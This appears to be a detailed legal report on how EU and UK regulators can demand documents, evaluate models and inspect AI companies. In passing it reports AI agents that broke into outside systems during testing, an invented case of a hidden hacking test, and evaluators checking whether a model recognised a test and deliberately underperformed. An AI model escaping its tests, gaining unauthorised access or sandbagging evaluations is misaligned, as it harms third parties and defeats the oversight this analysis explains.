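An authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the whole Act. Article 79 requires companies to cooperate. If fundamental rights are at risk, the authority must also inform and work with the bodies that protect those rights.

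If the software fails the evaluation, the authority orders the vendor to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The vendor has at most 15 working days to comply, or fewer if a product law sets a shorter limit. That may be enough to delete a faulty rule from the code, but it is very little time to collect new data and retrain a model. Before issuing the order, the authority must normally give the vendor at least ten working days to respond, and the order must state its exact grounds.

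A vendor that does nothing faces a provisional ban on its software or its withdrawal from the national market. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which generally have three months to object. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified and the other states must also take appropriate steps. A well-founded case in Ireland could therefore remove the software from the whole EU market.

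A provider that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher figure applies in both cases, except for SMEs and, since the Omnibus, small mid-caps, which face the lower one. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for breaching its duties. An SME with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €1.2 million for such a breach, or €400,000 for a misleading reply.

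The penalty for misleading replies does not clearly cover an outright refusal. The authority would probably treat a refusal as a breach of the provider's duty to demonstrate conformity on request, which carries the higher maximum fine, or use penalties in national law. The AI Office's position is clearer, because the Omnibus lets it fine the companies it supervises for ignoring its orders and impose daily payments until they comply.

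### What authorities can use before December 2027

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the powers took effect, but the rights to datasets and source code concern high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements do not apply to hiring software until December 2027. Until then, an authority cannot show that it needs source code to assess conformity with those requirements, and it has no right to a technical file that the vendor doesn't yet have to write. Article 77 bodies therefore have little to request. For software already on sale by December 2027, these limits could last until its design changes significantly.

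The general powers in Regulation 2019/1020 are more useful today because they cover every AI system within the Act's scope. Authorities can use them to enforce the prohibitions, including the ban on most systems that infer people's emotions at work. If a vendor's software scored applicants' facial expressions in video interviews, an authority could already demand documents or take a sample. The powers also support the transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. Breaches can cost €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

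Until the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply, an equality body may be more help to a rejected job applicant than a market surveillance authority. It can already demand the employer's shortlisting records if national equality law gives it that power.

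## What can the European Commission demand from makers of general-purpose models?

The European Commission can demand documents and answers from any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also test the model with as much access as the company's own employees have, and order the company to restrict or recall it. The AI Office has held these powers on the Commission's behalf since 2 August 2026. Nobody has to approve a general-purpose model before its release, so these powers are the main legal check on what the company says about it.

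### From informal talks to a fine

The Commission can take five steps, each more forceful than the last:

1. In an informal dialogue, the AI Office asks questions and the provider answers as far as it chooses.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission sends a request for information.
3. Under Article 92, it evaluates the model, using its own staff or independent experts.
4. Under Article 93, it requires the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
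5. Under Article 101, it fines the provider.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical talks and uses its formal powers only when talks are not enough. But talks depend on the company's goodwill. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

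The Commission can request the technical documentation that providers must keep and, as RGPD's *Article 91* shows, any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That could include emails about a test or results left out of the official file.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Commission may check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate an EU-wide risk from a model with systemic risk, without first requesting information. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of outside experts, is the typical reason for such an investigation but is not required. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

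Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission may hold another dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases in which companies promise to change their behaviour and avoid a formal finding that they broke the law.

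The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €200 million up to €15 million. Before fining a provider, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can review both the decision and the amount.

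ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the same maximum to four kinds of conduct: breaking the Act's rules, ignoring or misleading the Commission when it requests information, disobeying a measure under Article 93, and refusing access to the model. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such reduction. For the company with a €20 billion turnover, the mistake would understate the risk of refusing by €400 million.

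### The first requests, and what "simple" meant

The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and describes two sets of questions.

The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the developers, but she said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

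The other questions, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". That wording could mislead a lawyer who knows EU competition law, because under that law only a formal decision makes a reply compulsory. A company can leave a "simple request" unanswered without risking a fine, although it must not give a misleading answer.

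The AI Act makes no such distinction. Blue Note Logic's *Article 91* says that the provider must supply the information the Commission requests. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, whatever its title, so the companies had to reply.

A company that ignores a simple request breaks the law, but it could argue that it had no fair warning of a fine. Article 91 requires the letter to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but does not require a warning about fines for not answering. Article 92, by contrast, requires a demand for model access to mention the fines for refusing it. This difference may be why, in Euractiv's account, the Commission would respond to silence with a new request and consider a fine only if the company ignored that one too.

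### What an evaluation can open up

Article 92 itself says little about how deep an evaluation can go. It mentions application programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026. Under it, the Commission may demand access to:

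- the model through application programming interfaces
- the source code
- the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the system's state during an interaction, with the ability to change it

The regulation also mentions "internal access" without defining it, and says that access may include every level available to the provider's employees. If the provider's researchers can use versions of a model without the safety training, the Commission could too.

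The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, and set a deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, because an evaluator running thousands of long hacking tasks over a slow connection might not finish. The provider must remove technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. A cap like the one on Apollo Research's reading of OpenAI's models could be challenged on this basis.

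These rules are much less restrictive for the examiner than the last-resort conditions for high-risk systems. The Commission only has to show that the access is appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so it could obtain the weights of a frontier model more easily than an Irish authority could obtain the source code of hiring software.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's tests, as far as necessary to keep the tests sound and confidential. Uuk (2026) supports this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. For instance, if it saw repeated attempts to attack a simulated power station, it could train the model to refuse that task. But logs also help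 a company detect theft and work out what happened when a test goes wrong, so evaluators who have logging disabled would need to keep thorough records of their own.

Neither Articles 91 to 93 and 101 nor the regulation expressly lets the Commission enter a provider's premises, whereas the rules on AI systems do include such a power. The closest equivalent is access to hosting infrastructure, but this is listed as a way to reach the model, and a provider could probably comply by offering a remote connection. The articles also don't expressly let officials compel employees to give interviews.

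### Who would do the testing?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figure of over 40 covers the whole unit, so probably fewer people can run a difficult model evaluation.

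Christoph reports that the organisation Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, although the two figures may not cover the same jobs. Recruitment is also hard. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes candidates who took other jobs while they waited, and a rule that staff must be EU citizens.

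Outside experts can fill some of the gap. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel for renewable two-year terms. Citizenship is less of an obstacle for the panel, and the Commission lists members from the United States, Canada and China. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider and alert the AI Office to systemic risks. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

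The Commission can appoint panel members directly as evaluators. It can also choose from a standing list after an open call, or hire experts through public procurement. Each expert must declare their interests and protect confidential material.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider their links with AI companies, including contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the rule would exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience, who gained it by testing models under agreements with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, sits on the panel and co-founded Apollo Research, which has had staff working inside OpenAI. The Commission would have to weigh that connection before asking him to evaluate an OpenAI model.

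A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection can end the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. This makes it difficult for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

### Interim measures and the right to reply

The Commission can send requests and evaluate a model before it opens formal proceedings. If it then plans to impose a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes.

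The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only at that point. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts the provider has hired can generally read the documents on the file unredacted, but cannot share them with the provider's employees. The engineers who know the model best may therefore have to respond to evidence they have seen only in part.

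The Commission normally has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, but the total usually cannot exceed ten years.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement (the evidence points to one at first sight) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

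### What the final rules left out

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the broad access powers in the Commission's March 2026 draft but asked for seven changes. The final text includes only some of them.

| What the institute asked for | What the final regulation contains |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules for experts, with public declarations of interest and a 12-month bar on joining a provider afterwards | A declaration of interest, a duty to remain independent during the appointment and a power to end it, but no bar afterwards |
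| Interim measures that expressly cover models already on the market and remain available once proceedings open | Neither |
| Confidentiality for the identity of companies that complain about a provider | No express rule |
| Grounds, procedure and limits for periodic penalty payments | Rules on time limits that mention such payments, but nothing on when or how to impose them |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for civil society to submit evidence | Neither |
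| Evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk | No minimum period |
| Access to versions with and without safety measures | No express mention, but access to all elements the evaluation needs and up to employee level |

The last omission probably matters least. A company would struggle to argue that a version its researchers use every day lies outside employee-level access.

The lack of daily penalty payments is a more serious gap. If a provider refuses access to its model's weights, the Commission can fine it, but the fine does not grow with each day of delay. The AI Office can impose daily payments on companies whose AI systems it supervises, so it has less leverage over a model provider than over those companies.

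Complainants also take a risk, since a small company that builds its product on someone else's model could lose access to that model after reporting the provider. In the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office promises to treat such reports confidentially. This helps, but a promise on a website protects complainants less than a rule in the regulation would.

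### Do the rules cover models that nobody has released?

The powers faced their first serious legal challenge over two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily.

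The AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, as quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

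Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites the Euronews report, in which Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry says that the Act very clearly does not cover development and testing. The Act's definitions support him. The term "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. The law firm Weil adds that models used solely for internal purposes generally fall outside the rules.

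However, Weil notes exceptions for internal models that are essential for providing a product or service and for those that affect individuals' rights. A company might, for example, use an unreleased model every day to write the software it sells. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies four readings of the Act that would cover internal use and tests them against the Act's research exemptions.

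Some duties also seem to begin before release. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, the main stage of training. The European Commission notes that companies must also report the most advanced models while still developing them, which suggests that the Act covers unreleased models too.

The Commission's argument is narrower. An anonymous official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

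The comparison shows why a regulator would want authority over such an incident, but not that the Act grants it. In EU product law, placing something on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. A model that hacks a company has not been supplied to that company in any ordinary sense. If the developer never releases the model, Scannell's reading of the Act is better.

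The Commission has a stronger case if the developer later sells the same model in the EU. The developer must then document its evaluations and show that it assessed the model's risks, and an escape during testing would be important evidence on both points. The Commission could also ask whether the incident exposes weaknesses in how the company protects the models it already sells. In either case, the Commission would not have to argue that the break-in itself counted as a product launch.

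### Testing the former employee's account

The developer in the invented case has already released its model, so it cannot use this defence for the model as a whole. Suppose the model exceeds the computing threshold for systemic risk, and the former employee reports the hidden hacking test to the AI Office.

The Commission could start with an Article 91 request for the results of every internal hacking test of the model, including tests of earlier versions. If the developer objected that the earlier versions were only research, the Commission could answer that it needs those results to judge whether the developer properly assessed the risks of the released version. If the developer denied that a test took place and the Commission later proved that it had, the false answer alone could lead to a fine of up to €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

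The Commission could test the model before the reply arrived, because it recognises cyber offence as a systemic risk. It could demand the version without safety training and the tools that let the model act as an agent. Its experts would then need to build a well-defended network like the one the former employee described. With access to the weights and activations, they could also look for signs that the model recognised the test and performed below its ability.

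If a model repeatedly broke into computer systems, the Commission could require stronger safeguards, or the developer could offer a binding commitment to limit hacking tasks to vetted security firms. If the danger were urgent, the Commission could try to suspend sales through interim measures. The developer would object that the regulation mentions only preventing a model from reaching the market, but the word "including" suggests that other measures are possible.

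A successful break-in would show what the model can do, but the Commission needs the original test report to show that the developer knew about it and kept quiet. If the developer has deleted the report from the files it hands over, these articles give officials no express power to search its offices for another copy.

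## When may officials in the EU enter a company's premises?

Officials may enter an AI company's offices under three EU laws. The AI Act has allowed this since the summer of 2026 for certain AI systems, including the chatbots that large developers build on their own models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows it if a company handles personal data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) allows it if a company runs one of the largest online platforms or search engines. However, regulators have handled most AI cases by letter, and French police carried out the best-known office search.

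### Which AI systems the AI Office may inspect

The Digital Omnibus added Articles 75a to 75c to the AI Act, which set out the AI Office's powers over the systems it alone supervises. These include systems that a corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine or qualify as one themselves. Only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can count as very large under the DSA. xAI's chatbot Grok is covered because it is built into the social network X.

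Under the text on EUR-Lex, national authorities keep four kinds of system even if one group developed both the system and the model:

- AI related to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply
- some systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice

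The high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027, so an inspection today would have to concern other rules. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Act's prohibitions among the rules the Commission can already enforce. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

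### How an inspection works

Suppose users discover that an image generator will undress people in ordinary photographs. The developer built it on its own model and has an office in Dublin. A few test prompts would confirm the fault, but they might not prove a breach of the new prohibition. According to Recital 12, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a system not intended for such images is illegal only if the abusive output is foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The company's records would show which safeguards it considered and when it learned of the abuse.

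Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office must inform the Irish market surveillance authority before it inspects. It doesn't have to warn the company, because its power builds on the national authorities' right to inspect without notice. Officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation, the relevant fines and its right to have the Court of Justice review the decision. They may then:

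1. enter the company's business premises, land or property in the Union
2. examine books, data and other relevant material, whatever they are stored on
3. take copies or extracts
4. ask staff for oral or written explanations, and record the answers
5. seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires

Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compares the powers in Article 75a to those in EU competition law. Article 75a is narrower in at least one respect, because it mentions only the premises of the company under investigation, whereas competition officials can also search a director's home with a court's permission. Article 75a also does not clearly cover a data centre owned by a separate cloud company.

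If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office and can ask for police assistance. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter, the AI Office must apply for it, and it may also apply as a precaution. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, how serious the suspected breach is and how the company was involved.

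However, the judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand material from the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the decision. This prevents the 27 national court systems from applying different tests, but the Court may not rule until long after officials have copied the company's files.

The AI Office can use these powers without first opening a formal investigation, either on its own initiative or in response to a complaint. According to Agence Europe, an early draft would have required it to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The member states made this optional, and the final law keeps that change, so a complainant cannot force the AI Office to investigate.

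### Letters, orders and penalties

The AI Office can often get what it needs without a visit. It can ask for documents, datasets and, subject to the usual last-resort conditions, source code, by simple request or by decision. A company must answer if the Office issues a decision but may ignore a simple request, although it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer to one.

The Act makes no such distinction for general-purpose models. A developer could therefore lawfully ignore a letter headed "simple request" about its chatbot, but not one with the same heading about the underlying model, even if both came from the same office.

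The AI Office can also order a company to keep all data and documents needed to check its compliance. In the image generator case, the Office should probably issue this order before any visit. A company that then deleted its safety team's messages would break the order, whatever the messages contained.

As with models, the AI Office can close an investigation in return for binding commitments, such as blocking certain prompts and reporting how often users bypass the block. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision was based on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information from the company.

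Under Article 75c of the Act, a company that refuses an inspection can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But when officials arrive, Article 75a only requires them to mention the lower fine for incorrect or misleading answers. A company that turned them away could complain that nobody had warned it of the larger fine. The AI Office can avoid this argument by mentioning both.

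Daily payments may be the stronger threat. They can reach 5% of average daily turnover until the company submits to the inspection, answers fully or corrects the fault. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. A company that breaks the rules may also have to reimburse the full cost of supervision, including staff and technical resources.

### What data protection authorities have done

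Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand information, carry out audits and enter a company's premises, where it can examine the equipment that processes personal data. National procedure determines whether a judge must approve the entry. A company that refuses access can face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers cover the training of a general-purpose model if the training data include personal data, as they nearly always do when a developer collects text from the web.

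Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used the GDPR against chatbots more than any other authority. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach, it temporarily banned ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data. It suspended the ban on 11 April. The account of the investigation in the later court judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), mentions no visit to OpenAI's premises. The Garante sent OpenAI written requests for information in April and October 2023, and OpenAI answered both. After a written defence and a hearing, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

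On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the fine because the wrong authority had imposed it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cases that affect several countries. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of its proceedings. The court held that an unfinished case must move to the new lead authority, rejecting the Garante's argument that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports, the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

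The ruling makes Article 58 less useful outside Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. A developer can open an Irish subsidiary in the middle of a case and force another authority to hand over its file. The Garante can still act alone against companies with no EU establishment, but those companies are unlikely to have an office in Italy for it to enter.

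Two of its other fines probably fit that description:

- **Replika.** The Garante fined Luka, the American company behind this "virtual companion", €5 million. Its press release of 19 May 2025 describes technical checks that found the age verification still deficient, and a new inquiry into how Luka trained the underlying model. That inquiry began with a written request for information. Luka has challenged the fine in court.
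- **Character.AI.** According to the news agency Radiocor, the Garante fined Character Technologies €158,000 for failings that included late appointment of an EU representative. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000* dates the decision to 3 July 2026. Only companies without an EU establishment need such a representative, which would explain why the one-stop shop did not protect this one.

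Garante Privacy (2026) also describes an inquiry into tools that imitate people's faces and voices. The inquiry ended in a formal warning to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff.

Fines are a poor measure of what authorities have achieved. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT with making OpenAI publish a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduce age checks within weeks. The Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, and Meta resumed almost a year later with more safeguards. In August 2024 the same authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X using such posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek remains in force. In these cases the authorities got results by threatening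 to stop the processing, which requires much less evidence from inside the company than a fine does.

### Platforms, researchers and Grok

Article 75a closely follows the inspection powers that the DSA gives the European Commission. Under Article 69 of the DSA, officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and require explanations of a platform's algorithms, IT systems and business practices. They can also inspect other businesses likely to know about a suspected breach, which could include the outside developer of a platform's chatbot. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms while it monitors a platform, and appoint outside experts to help.

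Article 40 gives access to researchers as well as officials. A platform must explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms to the Commission or the national regulator in the country where it is based. That regulator can also require the platform to give data to vetted researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, and what platforms do about them. If a request would endanger the platform's security or trade secrets, the platform can ask for changes. Other qualified researchers have a simpler right of access to data already public on the platform.

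On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for deceptive blue checkmarks, an inadequate record of advertisements and obstruction of researchers' access to public data (summarised on a Japanese website in *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*). None of these breaches was about AI, but researchers need the same access to count the abusive images that an AI system posts on a platform.

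The Commission has since accepted corrective measures from X, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported in July. X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

The Commission's investigation of Grok concerns AI more directly. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission opened its investigation in January 2026 and had not announced a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

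Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

This omission also weakens oversight under the AI Act. The Omnibus's recitals make the DSA's risk assessments, safeguards and audits the "first point of entry" for examining AI on a very large platform. If a platform leaves its chatbot out of the risk assessment, officials have no assessment of it to start from. The recitals still allow the AI Office to investigate breaches of the AI Act on its own.

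The Commission may use evidence from a DSA investigation in an AI Act investigation, or the reverse, only if the company consents. For example, if officials enforcing the DSA found an email in which an engineer at X warned about Grok's image tool, the AI Office would have to obtain the email again under the AI Act unless X consented. This rule protects companies from being searched on one pretext for evidence of something else. It is also wasteful, since the Commission runs both investigations and they may concern the same images.

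### How the search in Paris differed

French police searched X's Paris office with the EU police agency Europol on 3 February 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The Paris prosecutor was investigating alleged manipulation of X's algorithms and had widened the case to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial by Grok.

Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that Musk did not appear when summoned for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the French status for suspects. If they ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation. Musk had earlier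 called the investigation politically motivated. In late August, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still pressing for Musk to become a formal suspect, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026).

A criminal search aims to prove an offence, and individuals as well as companies can face trial. Police can seize computers and original documents, while Article 75a allows only copying and sealing. The search doesn't depend on which regulator supervises the AI system or where the company has its European headquarters. But a suspect can refuse to answer questions, while a company under an AI Act inspection can face daily payments until its answers are correct and complete.

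A regulator that wants to know how a system works may learn more from staff who must explain it than from seized computers. Prosecutors also need to suspect a crime before they can search premises, and many breaches of the AI Act, such as poor technical documentation, are not crimes.

### Why a chatbot is easier to inspect than its model

The AI Act treats a chatbot as a product and applies the EU's product-safety powers to it, including the power to enter premises. It regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter, under which the Commission's powers are to request information and evaluate the models. The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's powers over systems but left the corresponding articles on models unchanged.

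| Law | Whose premises officials can enter | Maximum fine for refusing | Does the power reach a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 75a | Providers of the systems the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Only indirectly, through one of those systems |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Companies that process personal data | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Yes, as far as the model involves personal data |
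| DSA, Article 69 | Very large platforms and search engines, and businesses likely to know about a suspected breach | 1% of turnover | Yes, as far as the model affects the platform's compliance |

At a company like OpenAI, the chatbot and the model may share engineers, offices and files, so an inspection of the chatbot could turn up a report about the model. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act, but that Act also contains the rules on models.

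The company would object if the chatbot looked like a pretext for investigating something else. Officials must state the subject of an inspection and may examine only relevant material. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two competition inspections of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its officials beforehand on a suspicion outside the first inspection's stated subject. Evidence outside the stated subject is much safer to use if officials found it by accident than if they were looking for it.

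The distinction will often make little practical difference. If the Commission wants to know what a model can do, it will learn more from an evaluation with access to the weights than from searching the company's files. And if the records are in San Francisco, neither law lets officials enter the premises to collect them.

The limits on entry matter when the Commission needs to prove what a company in Europe knew. In the invented case of the hidden hacking test, the former employee's allegation concerns the developer's duties as a model provider. Even if the developer also sells a chatbot and has an office in Dublin, the AI Office could not enter that office solely to look for the test report. It would need a genuine suspicion about the chatbot, such as inadequate safeguards against illegal images. If the developer only sold its model to other businesses, the AI Office might have no such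 grounds for entry. The Irish data protection authority could enter the same office to investigate the model's training data, but the test report, which concerns breaking into company networks, would probably fall outside its remit.

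## How do UK regulators examine AI without a general AI law?

UK regulators examine AI with powers that Parliament gave them for other purposes, such as protecting personal data, making online services safer and supervising banks. No general law requires AI developers to be audited each year or before each release, so the UK is the main example of regulator-led auditing.

By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a general AI bill. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, according to Rough's House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (2026). But the plans the government announced in May included no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that common international principles should come before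 national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes the G20 will agree on safeguards in November 2027 and has set no timetable for a bill.

At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three of them can make a company pay for an outside expert to examine it: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

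### What the Information Commissioner can demand

The ICO enforces data protection law, which still closely resembles the EU's GDPR. The law covers hiring software because job applications contain personal data and, like the GDPR, it can cover the training of general-purpose models. The Data Protection Act 2018, as amended in 2025, lets the ICO issue three kinds of notice to investigate a company:

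- **Information notice.** The company must supply the information or documents the ICO asks for.
- **Assessment notice.** The company must let the ICO check whether it complies with the law. Officials can enter its premises, examine documents and equipment, and watch how it processes data.
- **Interview notice.** A current or former manager or employee must attend and answer questions.

The ICO can send a company an information notice or an assessment notice without suspecting it of wrongdoing, but it can send an interview notice only if it suspects a breach of data protection law or an offence under the Data Protection Act 2018.

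The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created the interview notice and lets the ICO use an assessment notice to make a company commission a report from an approved person. The company can nominate an expert, but the ICO can reject the nominee and choose someone else. The ICO also decides what the report must cover, which reduces the risk that an expert paid by the company will avoid difficult questions. The ICO could therefore get a thorough technical examination of a ranking model even if it were short of engineers.

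If a company ignores any of these notices, the ICO can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Knowingly giving a false answer is a criminal offence.

### The audits of recruitment tools

Companies took part voluntarily in the ICO's audits of AI recruitment tools, so the ICO did not need its compulsory powers. The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024, according to Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*. In its announcement, the ICO (2024) gives the number of companies only as "several".

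The ICO's auditors examined tools that find candidates, screen applications and help select people. They left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, as Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools* notes. The audits would therefore not have covered a vendor that ranks applicants with a general-purpose language model.

Many of the companies monitored their tools for accuracy and bias and corrected problems, but others had not tested accuracy, according to A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*. BCLP's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes tools that guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics (traits such as sex or race on which it is unlawful to discriminate). Auditors also found companies collecting personal data they did not need.

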